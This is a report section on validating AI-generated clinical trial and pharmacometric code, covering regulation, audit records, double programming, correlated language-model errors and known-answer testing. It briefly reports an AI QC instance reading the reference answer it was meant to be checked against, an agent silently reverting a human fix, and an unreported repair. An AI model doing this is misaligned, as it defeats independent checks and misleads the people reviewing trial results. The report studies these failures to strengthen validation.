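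In the EU, EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) mentions AI but has no chapter on it. Its definition of AI is so broad that it includes simple if-then rules, such as an automatic check that rejects an impossible birth date. The guideline covers systems that capture trial data and those that control other processes with the potential to affect participants or the reliability of the data. It is unclear whether this includes analysis software. When ICON (2023), which runs trials for drug companies and publishes NONMEM, asked about the scope, EMA encouraged "a more global reading". A cautious company would assume that the guideline covers its analysis systems.

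EMA also distinguishes configuring a system, which needs no programming knowledge, from customising it with new code, which does. With an AI agent, a pharmacologist with no programming knowledge can generate new code by asking for a control stream in one sentence. The company should check it as new code.

### A stricter draft for manufacturing

The EU's strictest text on language models, a draft called Annex 22, does not apply to clinical analysis. It belongs to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* presented it together with a revision of Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in manufacturing.

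Compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari explains in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that, for critical uses, draft Annex 22 allows only AI models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input. Language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and the final version may not include the ban. According to EMA (2026), the consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the agency expected a final text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that EMA was reassessing the exclusion and had called a workshop on it for the summer.

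Similar rules could later apply to clinical analysis. EMA notes that the proposed EU Biotech Act would require it to write AI guidance for clinical trials too, and that work will begin before the law passes.

### Four layers of software

An AI-written analysis depends on four layers of software, and a company can have different evidence for each.

| Layer | Example | When it changes | Evidence a company can have |
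|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting program or statistical package | NONMEM, Monolix, SAS, R | When the company installs a new version | The vendor's testing and the company's own installation tests |
| Reusable macros and packages | A company's SAS macro for adverse event tables | When someone edits or updates it | Tests of each function, repeated after every change |
| One-off analysis script | The control stream for one drug | With every analysis | Checks of this script and its results against the specification |
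| Language model that wrote the script | Claude, Gemini | When the vendor or the user switches version | Success rates on test tasks |

The company can rely partly on the vendor to validate the fitting program. FDA suggests reviewing the vendor's records of development, testing and change control. It also expects the company to be able to provide validation records during an inspection, even if the vendor created them.

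The software around a language model is ordinary code, so it belongs in the second layer and a company can test it like any other code. For example, running the same data through PKGPT's overfitting rule in mg/L and again in µg/L would have exposed the rule's flaw, because the result should not depend on the units.

Evidence about the language model is always statistical. Claude Opus 4.5 found the right structure in 96% of APOD's simulated runs, so a company can roughly estimate how often to expect a mistake on similar data, but it cannot determine from that rate whether a particular new script is correct.

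### SAS macros and R packages

Companies have long reused code in regulated work. By some estimates, SAS produces the results in 70–80% of electronic submissions to FDA. Large drug companies keep libraries of SAS macros, which are reusable programs that produce standard tables. A library typically has 200 to 600 components and has grown over 10 to 20 years. The company tests each macro once and retests it after every change. In each study, the programmer supplies the macro's settings, and reviewers concentrate on the settings and the resulting table.

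Modernizing the library is difficult because any edit to its source code triggers a new round of validation, which often costs more than the edit seems to be worth (Yan, 2026). *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* describes Yan's work on a library with 558 components and 373,000 lines of code. Only 22% of the components performed statistical calculations. Most of the others prepared data, formatted results or created the output files.

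Yan's solution leaves the macros unchanged and wraps them in a new layer that runs them and returns their results as structured data a language model can read. The macros keep their existing validation evidence, and only the wrapper needs new tests. Leaving the macros unchanged also prevents an agent's edit to one macro from changing the results of another that never calls it, which can happen when macros share data through global variables.

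Yan also offers a second route, replacing old macros with a much smaller set of new ones, which cut the company's own code by 92%. The company then has to show that the new programs give the same results as the old. In Yan's cell-by-cell comparison, all 4,764 cells in five reports matched on a public practice dataset. On 14 types of report from the company's own Phase III trial, an average of 82.7% of cells matched, and the best report reached 99.2%. A mismatch may be only a difference in formatting, so these figures do not measure how many results were wrong. Still, a perfect match on public data is weak evidence about a real trial. The same caution applies when an agent translates a SAS macro into R, because the translation is a new program. Even a perfect match would only show that it reproduces the old macro's results, including any mistakes.

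A company that uses open-source R packages did not write their code, and a new version can appear at any time. *From Automation to Audit-Readiness* (Maripally) describes the pharmaverse, a collection of R packages for trial reporting that includes admiral, which derives ADaM datasets. A company can read a package's code, run the developers' tests on its own installation, add tests for the functions it plans to use, and keep the tested version until someone approves a new one. Under E6(R3), the company is responsible for the validation of systems that others developed.

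A company can also tell its agent to use only packages the company has qualified in this way. Each script then contains less new code, but the agent can still call a function with the wrong settings. If the plan defines the baseline as the last blood pressure reading but the script specifies the mean of three, even a well-tested function will return the wrong baseline.

### Why a language model is not a compiler

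Modelers already rely on translated code that they never read. NONMEM's translator turns a control stream into Fortran, and a compiler turns the Fortran into machine code. An agent can seem like one more translator, from English into NONMEM, and modelers may be tempted to stop reading control streams as well.

One objection is that an agent's output varies. A given version of a compiler produces the same program from the same code every time, but PKGPT's three runs on the warfarin data did not agree. Another objection is that the company does not control the language model. A compiler stays on the server until the company replaces it, whereas the vendor of a hosted language model can change or retire it. FDA recommends that companies evaluate every software upgrade and validate it if the risk warrants, which a company cannot do if the vendor changes the model without notice.

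Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that the usual ways of testing an AI model work poorly for language models. It can be unclear whether the test data were in the training data, the model may construct its explanation after the fact, and the probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true.

A company could remove much of the variation by running an open-weight model on its own server with a frozen version and fixed settings. This would not remove the ambiguity of English, which often allows more than one correct translation into code. By contrast, a programming language has an exact definition, so there is a clear answer to whether a compiler has translated a line correctly. In the eye study, both the strict and the non-strict inequality were faithful to the aims, so even a perfectly repeatable language model would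 have had to choose between them arbitrarily.

Each generated script is a new program, so someone has to verify it against the specification, as M15 requires for code used in modeling. This applies even if the agent did well on earlier scripts.

### Can a company qualify an agent for one narrow task?

The objections are somewhat weaker if the company gives the agent a narrow task. *Utilizing AI for Automated Conversion of ADaM™ Specifications to R Code* (Ehmann and Offenbecker) describes such a setup at the drug company GSK. A language model receives the specification of one dataset as four text files and a prompt from a standard template. The template explains how to read the files, limits the code to six named R packages, and requires a check that every mandatory variable has a value. The paper recommends keeping the templates under version control.

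If the company also fixed the version of the language model and assembled a suite of specifications with known correct datasets, it could state an intended use, test it and repeat the tests after every change. That would be much like software validation. Ehmann and Offenbecker instead treat the code as a first draft that a programmer must run and check block by block. They found that the language model struggled with derived records, such as an average of several readings, partly because the specifications were incomplete.

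Passing a test suite is also weak evidence that every script in a submission is correct. If the agent writes 300 scripts for the suite and all are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But at a 1% error rate, a submission with 200 scripts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong script. For a 95% chance that all 200 are right, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 3,900 or lower. Showing that would take about 11,700 error-free tests, which is much more work than checking the 200 scripts.

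These calculations also assume that future tasks resemble the tests, and Yan's results show how far real data can differ from a public test set. Bhandari describes a client that used an AI tool to classify the risk of incidents at its factories. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, where words such as "sterile" signaled a serious incident. At a packaging site, it rated every incident medium or low. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it, and reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of results. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on. A company that qualified an agent on oral drugs would need a similar assessment before using it for infusions.

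Qualification is much easier to justify if the language model only chooses among programs that the company has already tested. Yan's new macros, for example, read their settings from configuration files, which a language model can draft. In population modeling, a template might offer one, two or three compartments, three forms of drug input, and linear or saturable elimination. The company could test all 18 resulting structures in advance. If the template fixed the exponent on weight at 0.75, the language model could not change it to 1. The language model could still choose the wrong structure, and a drug that needed a structure outside the template would get a poor model.

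A company can reasonably qualify an agent that fills in a tested template, and could then spend less time checking the code and more on the choice of settings. If an agent writes its own equations, as APOD's does, good test results are a reason to use it and perhaps to check its low-risk scripts less closely, but they don't replace verifying the script behind a dose or a trial's main result. Draft Annex 22 similarly calls for more review when a company tests an AI model less. The people who review the model's output become a documented and monitored part of the process, and they may have to check every output.

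The draft would also require an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To apply this standard to coding agents, a drug company would first have to measure how often its own programmers make mistakes, and few companies have done so.

### Records that let someone else repeat the analysis

E6(R3) lists analysis programs, quality control records and outputs among the essential records of a trial, which the sponsor should keep. Each output should be traceable to the program that produced it, carry a date and time, and have protection against changes. For an analysis that an agent wrote, another person would need:

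- the exact script behind the submitted results and the exact data it used;
- the versions of the fitting program, the compiler and every package or macro, with any random seeds;
- the version of the specification that the agent received;
- every prompt, including the templates and instructions that the tool adds automatically;
- the version and settings of the language model and of the software around it;
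- every run, including crashes and rejected models;
- every human edit, with the person's name, the time and the reason.

Ehmann and Offenbecker recommend logging prompts and responses together with the code. The log doesn't need to include everything on the screen, because FDA expects an audit trail to record deliberate actions such as saving a change, not each keystroke. ICH defines an audit trail as covering both automated and manual actions, so the trail should also include an agent's changes.

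Suppose the pharmacologist in the running example has data from 300 adults, and the plan specifies an exponent of 0.75. The log might look like this.

| Version | Author | Change | OFV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Writes the control stream with an exponent of 1 | 1,251 |
| 2 | Pharmacologist | Corrects the exponent to 0.75 | 1,250 |
| 3 | Agent | Rewrites the whole file to improve the residual-error model, and the exponent goes back to 1 | 1,215 |

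Someone who checked only the OFV would be pleased with version 3. A line-by-line comparison of versions 2 and 3 immediately shows that the error has returned, but only if the company has kept both. It is also safer to have an agent change a few lines than regenerate the whole script, because earlier checks no longer apply to any line that has changed.

The rejected runs matter too, because without them a reviewer could not tell whether the company had simply submitted the run it liked best.

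### What rerunning the script proves

A colleague can test these records by running the frozen script on the same data with the same software versions. If the results match the report, the numbers came from that script and those data, and nobody altered them by hand. A clean machine is best for this, because the script may depend on something left over from the agent's session, such as a dataset the agent had already filtered. The last digits may differ on a different processor or a newer version of the software, so the company should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept.

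A rerun would have exposed the unreported repair in the eye study, because the original script would have crashed again if someone had archived it as the final one.

A rerun cannot show that the script is correct. A wrong exponent gives the same wrong dose every time.

Rerunning the prompt will often produce a different script, and it may be impossible if the vendor has retired the language model. The submitted analysis is still reproducible, because NONMEM can run the finished control stream without the language model. But if the program called the language model each time it ran, for example to sort doctors' free-text notes into categories of side effects, the company would have to keep the language model or a record of every answer it gave.

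## Checking a program by writing it a second time

Double programming can find mistakes that a rerun would only reproduce, and it has long been the standard check on clinical trial datasets and tables. With language models, the second program takes almost no effort to write, but both programs are more likely to contain the same error.

### How double programming works

1. A statistician or lead programmer writes the specification, which gives the source and rule for every variable.
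2. The production programmer writes the program whose output will go to the regulator.
3. The quality-control (QC) programmer writes another program from the same specification, without looking at the production code.
4. A comparison tool matches the two outputs record by record and lists every value that differs.
5. The programmers trace each difference to its cause, correct whichever program is wrong, and repeat the comparison until nothing differs.

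Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure readings before the first dose were 142, 138 and 134. The production program uses the last reading, 134, as the baseline, and the QC program uses the mean, 138. The comparison flags this patient and most others with several readings. The programmers check the statistical analysis plan, which specifies the mean, and correct the production program. Gupta (2025) writes in *Is Double Programming Really Required For Validation?* that differences usually arise because one programmer forgot a condition or detail in the specification.

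If the trial protocol calls for the mean but the specification mistakenly says "last reading", both programs return 134 and their outputs match. Double programming cannot catch an error in the specification, because both programmers follow it. It also misses errors in the source data and misreadings that both programmers share.

The two programs may also be less independent than the procedure suggests. Finnemeyer and Phares note that QC programmers usually check their work against the production results as they go. At worst, a QC programmer adjusts the code until it matches the production output, and so reproduces the production programmer's error.

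### What regulators accept instead

FDA requires accurate and traceable results but leaves the method to the sponsor, so double programming is optional. Britain's medicines regulator lists independent programming as one of six acceptable approaches. The others are checking output against the raw data combined with code review, using previously validated code, checking the software's logs, checking newly derived variables, and reviewing spreadsheet formulas.

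Many groups already use double programming selectively. Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 academic trial units in the UK for *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*. Of these, 24 used independent programming, mostly for the primary outcome, and ten used code review. Only three of the 24 used a formal risk assessment to decide where to apply independent programming. Gamble and colleagues recommend considering the impact of an error, its likelihood, and how easily someone would notice it.

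Finnemeyer and Phares recommend reserving double programming for outputs where errors are both likely and serious, such as complex efficacy figures, and using lighter checks for simple safety listings. Drug companies have been slow to follow such advice. In a survey by their working group, programmers reported still double-programming every dataset in the standard CDISC formats.

Software can also check whether the tables in a report agree with one another. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026), by three statisticians at Daiichi Sankyo, describes a system in which a language model can help match labels that mean the same thing in different tables, while ordinary code does all the arithmetic. Such a check would detect two tables that gave different numbers of treated patients, but not a wrong baseline rule that affected every table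 equally.

### How many errors survive

The value of double programming depends on how often the two programs make the same mistake. Suppose the production program is wrong on a share p of the variables, and when it is wrong, the QC program gives the same wrong result with probability c. If the programmers resolve every difference correctly, the share of variables that are still wrong is

p × c.

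With 500 variables and p = 2%, the production program gets 10 wrong. If the QC program was also wrong on 2% of variables and the two programs failed independently, c would be at most 2%. The table shows what happens as c rises.

| c | Errors found | Errors that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 63% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 99% |

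The last column assumes that errors in different variables are unrelated.

Comparing the outputs does not measure c. If c were 100%, the two outputs would match perfectly and both would contain all 10 errors. Few differences may therefore mean that the production program has few errors or that the QC program shares most of them. Measuring c requires a correct answer from another source.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

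Engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. A related design on the Airbus A310 ran two programs for the wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. Engineers justified both designs by assuming that separately written programs rarely fail together.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the universities of Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference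 program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also allow an estimate of c for single inputs. When a Virginia program failed, a randomly chosen California program failed on the same input about 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.08% if failures were independent. Some pairs were far worse than average. One California program failed on all 323 inputs where one Virginia program failed.

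About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They left the cause open but raised the possibility that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson called some of these critics' statements inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

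### Language models repeat each other's mistakes

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed on a million new inputs. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

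Their counts give a rough value for c. Suppose a company had checked one of the 21 faulty programs against a program chosen at random from the other 47. There is about a 25% chance that the two would have failed on exactly the same inputs, in which case a comparison would probably have shown no difference. At that rate, 2.5 of the 10 errors in the example above would go undetected.

The most common fault was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in different programming languages.

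Ron and colleagues are more optimistic about redundancy than these figures suggest. When every possible group of three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. However, more than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and voting works especially well when one program is much worse than the rest.

Studies that use questions instead of code have measured a different part of c, namely how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, where chance would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87%. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%,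 below the 90.5% of the best single model.

These percentages leave out the cases where the second model is right, so they are not values of c. If a second model were wrong on 40% of the variables that the first got wrong, and gave the same wrong value in 60% of those cases, c would be 24%. Code also allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, but clinical specifications usually leave more room for a shared misreading than a quiz or a geometry problem.

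None of these studies used clinical trial code, so c is unknown for an analysis dataset or a control stream. But they do not support a value near 2% when two current language models write the programs. A company that has not measured c should assume that a substantial share of errors will go undetected.

### A Merck study of AI-written QC programs

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, tested whether Claude could take over the QC programmer's work. They cite an estimate that QC takes 30–50% of all programming effort. In their design, one instance of Claude writes the production code and another, under separate credentials, writes the QC code. The QC instance receives the specification and the raw trial data but never the production code, logs or conversations.

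The QC instance must first produce what Yan and Zhang call a trace tree. The tree has one entry for each derived variable, with the relevant line of the specification, the source data, the rule in plain steps, the unusual cases, any ambiguities, and a check that the result should pass. For example, the entry for the date of first treatment gives the rule as the earliest dosing date for each patient. If a patient has no dosing record, the date is missing. The specification does not cover incomplete dosing dates, so the agent flags the question for a person. A human programmer approves or changes the tree before Claude writes the code.

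The tree shows the reviewer how the agent has interpreted the specification before it writes the code. If the tree defined baseline as the "last reading before the first dose", a statistician who remembered the protocol could spot that the rule was wrong. Yan and Zhang caution that the agent's stated reasoning in the tree may differ from what its code does.

Yan and Zhang evaluated the system on public data from an Alzheimer's disease trial with 254 patients. They had Claude write QC programs in Python for five datasets and compared 54 of the variables with validated reference datasets.

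| Dataset | Records | Average match | Variables that matched on every record | Ambiguities flagged | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (ADSL) | 254 | 99.6% | 24 of 27 | 6 | 15 min |
| Adverse events (ADAE) | 1,191 | 99.9% | 7 of 10 | 2 | 8 min |
| Time to event (ADTTE) | 254 | 100% | 6 of 6 | 1 | 5 min |
| Laboratory tests (ADLBC) | 37,132 | 99.2% | 4 of 5 | 0 | 8 min |
| Cognitive scores (ADADAS) | 12,463 | 97.1% | 2 of 6 | 2 | 10 min |

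Average match rates were 97.1% to 100%, but 11 of the 54 variables (20%) had at least one mismatch. In the cognitive dataset, the agent assigned 9% of records to a different analysis visit. Baseline weight differed for 6% of patients because the specification did not make clear which visit to use. All 13 automatic checks of the output's logic passed despite these mismatches, including one that a patient's first treatment date never falls after the last.

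The agent flagged 11 ambiguities before it wrote any code, and Yan and Zhang judged all of them to be genuine gaps in the specification. This may be the most useful result of the study, because ordinary double programming reveals a gap only if the two programmers fill it differently. Yan and Zhang conclude that the agent had flagged the cause of every remaining mismatch, but their table shows no ambiguities for the laboratory dataset, where one variable still differed because the two versions used different codes for normal, high and low results.

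An automatic code review produced 207 findings. Most concerned style, such as functions longer than 80 lines, and many of the warnings about fixed values in the code were false alarms. The one serious finding was that the program for the patient dataset read the reference answer to work out the rule for pooling small trial sites, because the specification did not define how many patients a site needed to avoid being pooled. In a real study, this would be like a QC programmer copying the production output, and c for that variable would be 100%. The planned barrier between the two instances would have blocked access to the reference answer, but the test did not enforce it.

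The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review of the trace trees and flagged questions. Programmers who know the datasets estimated that manual QC would take three to five days. The review covered 138 tree entries at an average of 20 seconds each, which is very little time for a derivation with several steps.

The study did not measure c, because Yan and Zhang compared Claude's programs with a human-validated reference instead of a second AI program. They warn that two instances of the same model share the same weights and will tend to misread a specification in the same way. Separate credentials prevent copying but do not remove that tendency, so they describe the human QC programmer as the only truly independent reviewer. They also acknowledge that the trial's specifications were better than most. The reference datasets are public, so Claude may have seen them in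 training, which would make the match rates higher than they would be on a new trial.

### Making the two programs less alike

A company that wants AI-written QC code can reduce c by deliberately making the second program differ from the first. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much several such changes help. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. The researchers then had groups of three programs vote and calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent programs the vote achieved.

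| What varied between the programs | Gain if it was the same | Gain if it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the language model helped most, and rewording the prompt hardly helped. Even with different models, voting achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would give. Failures overlapped most on inputs at the edge of the permitted range, which is also where most of the agents in the eye study made the same mistake with an inequality. The voting study did not include the largest models of its time, so the percentages may differ for current models.

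Using a better model can help more than using a different one. No combination in the study was more reliable than the best single model, because weaker partners outvoted it. Double programming involves no voting, so a weaker second model can still expose errors, though it also produces more false differences for people to investigate. A stronger model reduces p, but c may rise because strong models tend to make similar mistakes. If p falls from 2% to 0.5% and c rises from 25% to 60%, the number of surviving errors among 500 variables still falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

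A human QC programmer should be less likely than another AI to repeat the mistakes in an AI-written production program, although the evidence for this is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research on software tests in which language models' mistakes clustered while human mistakes were spread widely. The advantage disappears if the human asks the same assistant to write the QC program or starts from the production code. Since human programming is expensive, it makes most sense for the primary endpoint and for the patient dataset that every other result depends on.

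None of these changes helps if the specification is wrong. Catching that error would require two people to write separate specifications from the trial protocol. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, so they differed only in wording. A drug company could have a second statistician derive the primary endpoint from the protocol alone, which would expose the wrong baseline rule in the blood pressure example. Deriving every variable twice this way would be too much work.

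Some developers want to make the specification more precise instead. Busa (2026), in *Why Standards Matter More Than Code in the Age of GenAI*, argues that language models write more consistent code from machine-readable specifications than from prose. Busa, who co-founded a company in this field, reports no measurements. If the approach works, programs will disagree less often because fewer will be based on a misreading of the plan. But an error in the machine-readable specification will reach every program written from it, so comparing the programs won't reveal it.

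That makes it more important to check the specification directly. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language for writing analysis plans as programs. It checks whether a study's design, hypotheses and analysis fit together, and can produce computer-checked proofs of properties such as the false-positive rate, under stated assumptions. This could catch a plan that tests several endpoints without controlling the overall false-positive rate, but not one that names the last blood pressure reading when the protocol calls for the mean, since both are valid statistics.

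### Refitting a model in a second program

For a population model, the closest equivalent to double programming is to rewrite the model for a second fitting program and fit the same data. A model written in NONMEM might be rewritten in Monolix or nlmixr2. The programs use different syntax and sometimes different conventions, so a slip in one file is less likely to recur in the other. For example, NONMEM takes a variance where Monolix takes a standard deviation, so a modeler who enters a standard deviation in both files would be wrong only in NONMEM.

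The programs all estimate parameters by maximizing the same likelihood, but they approximate its integral in different ways. NONMEM and nlmixr2 offer both the first-order conditional method and a simulation-based method called SAEM, while Monolix relies on SAEM (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2026, *NoLimits.jl*). Two correct fits will therefore give slightly different estimates. If the estimates disagree, running SAEM in both programs shows whether the choice of method is the cause.

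The modeler should compare predictions before fitting anything. Both programs should solve the same equations, so when every parameter is fixed at the same value in both, their predictions for the typical patient should agree to at least four significant digits. In the running example, both should predict 1.55 mg/L 2.56 hours after a 100 mg dose. If the predictions don't agree to four digits, the equations, units or dosing records differ.

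After fitting, the standard error provides a natural scale for comparison. With 300 adults and 30% variability in clearance, the standard error of the typical clearance is at least

0.3 / √300 = 1.7%, or about 0.09 L/h.

Both programs use the same patients, so sampling variation cannot explain a difference between their estimates, which should be much smaller than the standard error. A tolerance of half a standard error would accept estimates of 5.00 and 5.03 L/h but not 5.00 and 5.10. The modeler also has to convert NONMEM's variances to standard deviations before comparing them with Monolix's. M15 leaves such criteria to the sponsor, so the analysis plan should set the tolerance before anyone sees the second fit.

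The two programs may leave different constants out of the OFV, so the modeler should compare only the change in OFV between two models. If adding weight as a covariate lowers the OFV by 6 in NONMEM, it should lower the OFV by a similar amount in nlmixr2.

Two programs can agree closely on parameter estimates even when one contains an error that matters for dosing. Suppose the NONMEM file has the wrong exponent on weight, 1, and the Monolix file has the correct 0.75. The 300 adults weigh between 60 and 80 kg, so the two clearance estimates for a 70 kg patient typically agree within about 0.1%. Since both exponents are fixed, neither appears in the table of estimates. For a 10 kg child given 23 mg, however, the NONMEM model predicts an AUC of 32.2 mg·h/L and the Monolix model predicts 19.8. The comparison therefore has to include predictions for the patients whose dose depends on the model,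 even if the data contain no one like them.

Whoever writes the second file also has to work from the analysis plan. If the pharmacologist asks an agent to translate the NONMEM file into Monolix, a faithful translation will carry over the exponent of 1, and the two models will agree at every weight.

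## Tests whose correct answer is known in advance

To find an error that two programs share, a tester needs an answer that did not come from either program. For a single patient, the tester can work out the answer with a calculator. In a simulated trial, the tester knows the true clearance because they chose it.

### Hand calculations

The area under the concentration curve (AUC) times clearance must equal the dose. In the running example, a 70 kg patient who takes 100 mg has an AUC of 20 mg·h/L and a clearance of 5 L/h, and 20 × 5 = 100 mg. To check a control stream, the tester uses it to predict concentrations until almost no drug is left, calculates the AUC and multiplies it by the clearance. If the predictions stop at 24 hours, the AUC is only 18.0 mg·h/L and the product is 90 mg, because the other 10 mg is still in the body.

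The same calculation would reveal an extra dose caused by a wrong ADDL value, because the product for a week of 100 mg a day would be 800 mg instead of 700 mg.

Some wrong code passes this check. Suppose an agent writes its own solver for the differential equation, and the solver uses one-hour steps. With ka at 1 per hour, it empties the gut in a single step, so the predicted concentration reaches 2.0 mg/L after one hour and then falls by 10% an hour. The area under that curve is exactly 20, so the product is again 100 mg, but the peak is 29% too high. Comparing the output with the closed formula reveals the error, because the formula gives 1.19 mg/L at one hour and a peak of 1.55 mg/L at 2.56 hours.

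Many models have no closed-form solution, but the tester can choose inputs for which such a model reduces to a simple one. With saturable elimination, for example, clearance is nearly constant at very low concentrations, so predictions for a tiny dose should follow the Bateman equation. *Simulating the landscape eco-evolution of host-pathogen systems with CDMetaPOP* applies the same idea to a program that simulates the spread of disease. When the program was set to match the assumptions of four classical epidemic models, the average of 100 runs agreed closely with those models' solutions.

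Units must balance too. Clearance in L/h divided by volume in L gives 1/h, as ke requires. If doses are in mg and concentrations in µg/L, the code needs a factor of 1,000, and without it NONMEM would estimate a volume of 0.05 L instead of 50 L. A unit check can't find a wrong exponent on WT/70, because a ratio of two weights has no units, whatever power it is raised to.

For a statistical program, the tester can invent a few patients and work out their rows by hand. The patient in the blood pressure example should have a baseline of 138. For each limit in the plan, one invented patient should have a value exactly at that limit. In the eye study, writing that test would have forced someone to decide whether an eye exactly at the limit belonged in the analysis.

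### Relations between two runs

Nobody can calculate the OFV of a real dataset by hand, but a tester may know how a result should respond when the input changes. Software engineers call checking such a relation metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, and one relation can serve any number of automatically generated tests. The relations should come from knowledge of the field and from the specification, as *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* recommends.

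In a linear model, doubling the dose doubles every concentration, so if 100 mg gives a peak of 1.55 mg/L, 200 mg should give 3.10 mg/L. If it doesn't, the code contains something nonlinear, such as saturable elimination that the plan did not specify. Reordering the patients should change the estimates only by rounding error. If they change more than that, the code may be carrying a value from one patient to the next, for instance by filling in a missing weight from the row above. In a trial analysis, swapping the two treatment labels should change a hazard ratio of 0.80 to its reciprocal, 1.25.

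A change of units should rescale only certain parameters. The table gives the estimates to expect after converting one column of the dataset and leaving the doses in mg.

| Parameter | Original data | Concentrations in µg/L | Times in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 5 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| Volume | 50 | 0.05 | 50 |
| ka | 1 | 1 | 0.017 |
| ω for clearance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Rerunning an analysis in different units is a good way to find hard-coded numbers. Suppose a script deletes every concentration below 0.25, the assay limit in mg/L. After conversion to µg/L, a reading of 0.20 becomes 200, so the script keeps it, and the clearance estimate changes by more than the expected factor of 1,000.

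A tester can judge whether a set of relations is good enough by planting errors in the code and counting how many the relations expose. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) develops a measure of this kind, so far only for small programs with a single numerical output. If the tester planted an exponent of 1 in the running example, the wrong code would pass every test in this subsection so far. Catching the error requires a relation that involves weight. Under the plan, halving a patient's weight multiplies clearance by 0.5^0.75 = 0.59, but the wrong code multiplies it by 0.50.

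### Parameter recovery

The tests so far check predictions. Parameter recovery checks the whole fitting process, including whether the planned trial has enough data to estimate the parameters:

1. Choose true values, such as a clearance of 5 L/h, a volume of 50 L, a ka of 1 per hour and an ω of 0.3.
2. Simulate a trial with the planned number of patients, doses and sampling times.
3. Fit the simulated data as if they were real, and save the estimates and their 95% confidence intervals.
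4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random numbers, for example 500 times.
5. Compare the 500 sets of estimates with the true values.

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) gives formulas for the comparison. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Precision is measured by the standard deviation of the estimates across the simulated trials. Coverage is the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval.

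These measures are themselves uncertain because the number of simulated trials is limited. With 500 trials, the standard error of the coverage is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097,

or about 1 percentage point. An observed coverage of 94% is therefore consistent with a correct program, and 90% is not. For clearance in a trial of 300 adults, the estimates should spread by about 0.09 L/h, so the standard error of the bias is 0.09 / √500 = 0.004 L/h. An average estimate of 5.03 would be a real bias, but one of only 0.6%, which is why the tester should decide beforehand how much bias matters. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 published articles with simulation studies and found that 93 did not mention this kind of uncertainty.

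They also recommend looking at the failed fits first, since the failures probably depend on some feature of the data. If NONMEM crashes on the hardest 60 of 500 trials, the other 440 will make the program look better than it is.

Recovery tests can show the effect of a data-handling rule as well as errors in the equations. If the simulated trials include an assay limit, the tester will see how much deleting samples below it biases the clearance estimate. A mismatch in volume like the one in Simon and von Fabeck's paper would also stand out after a few repetitions.

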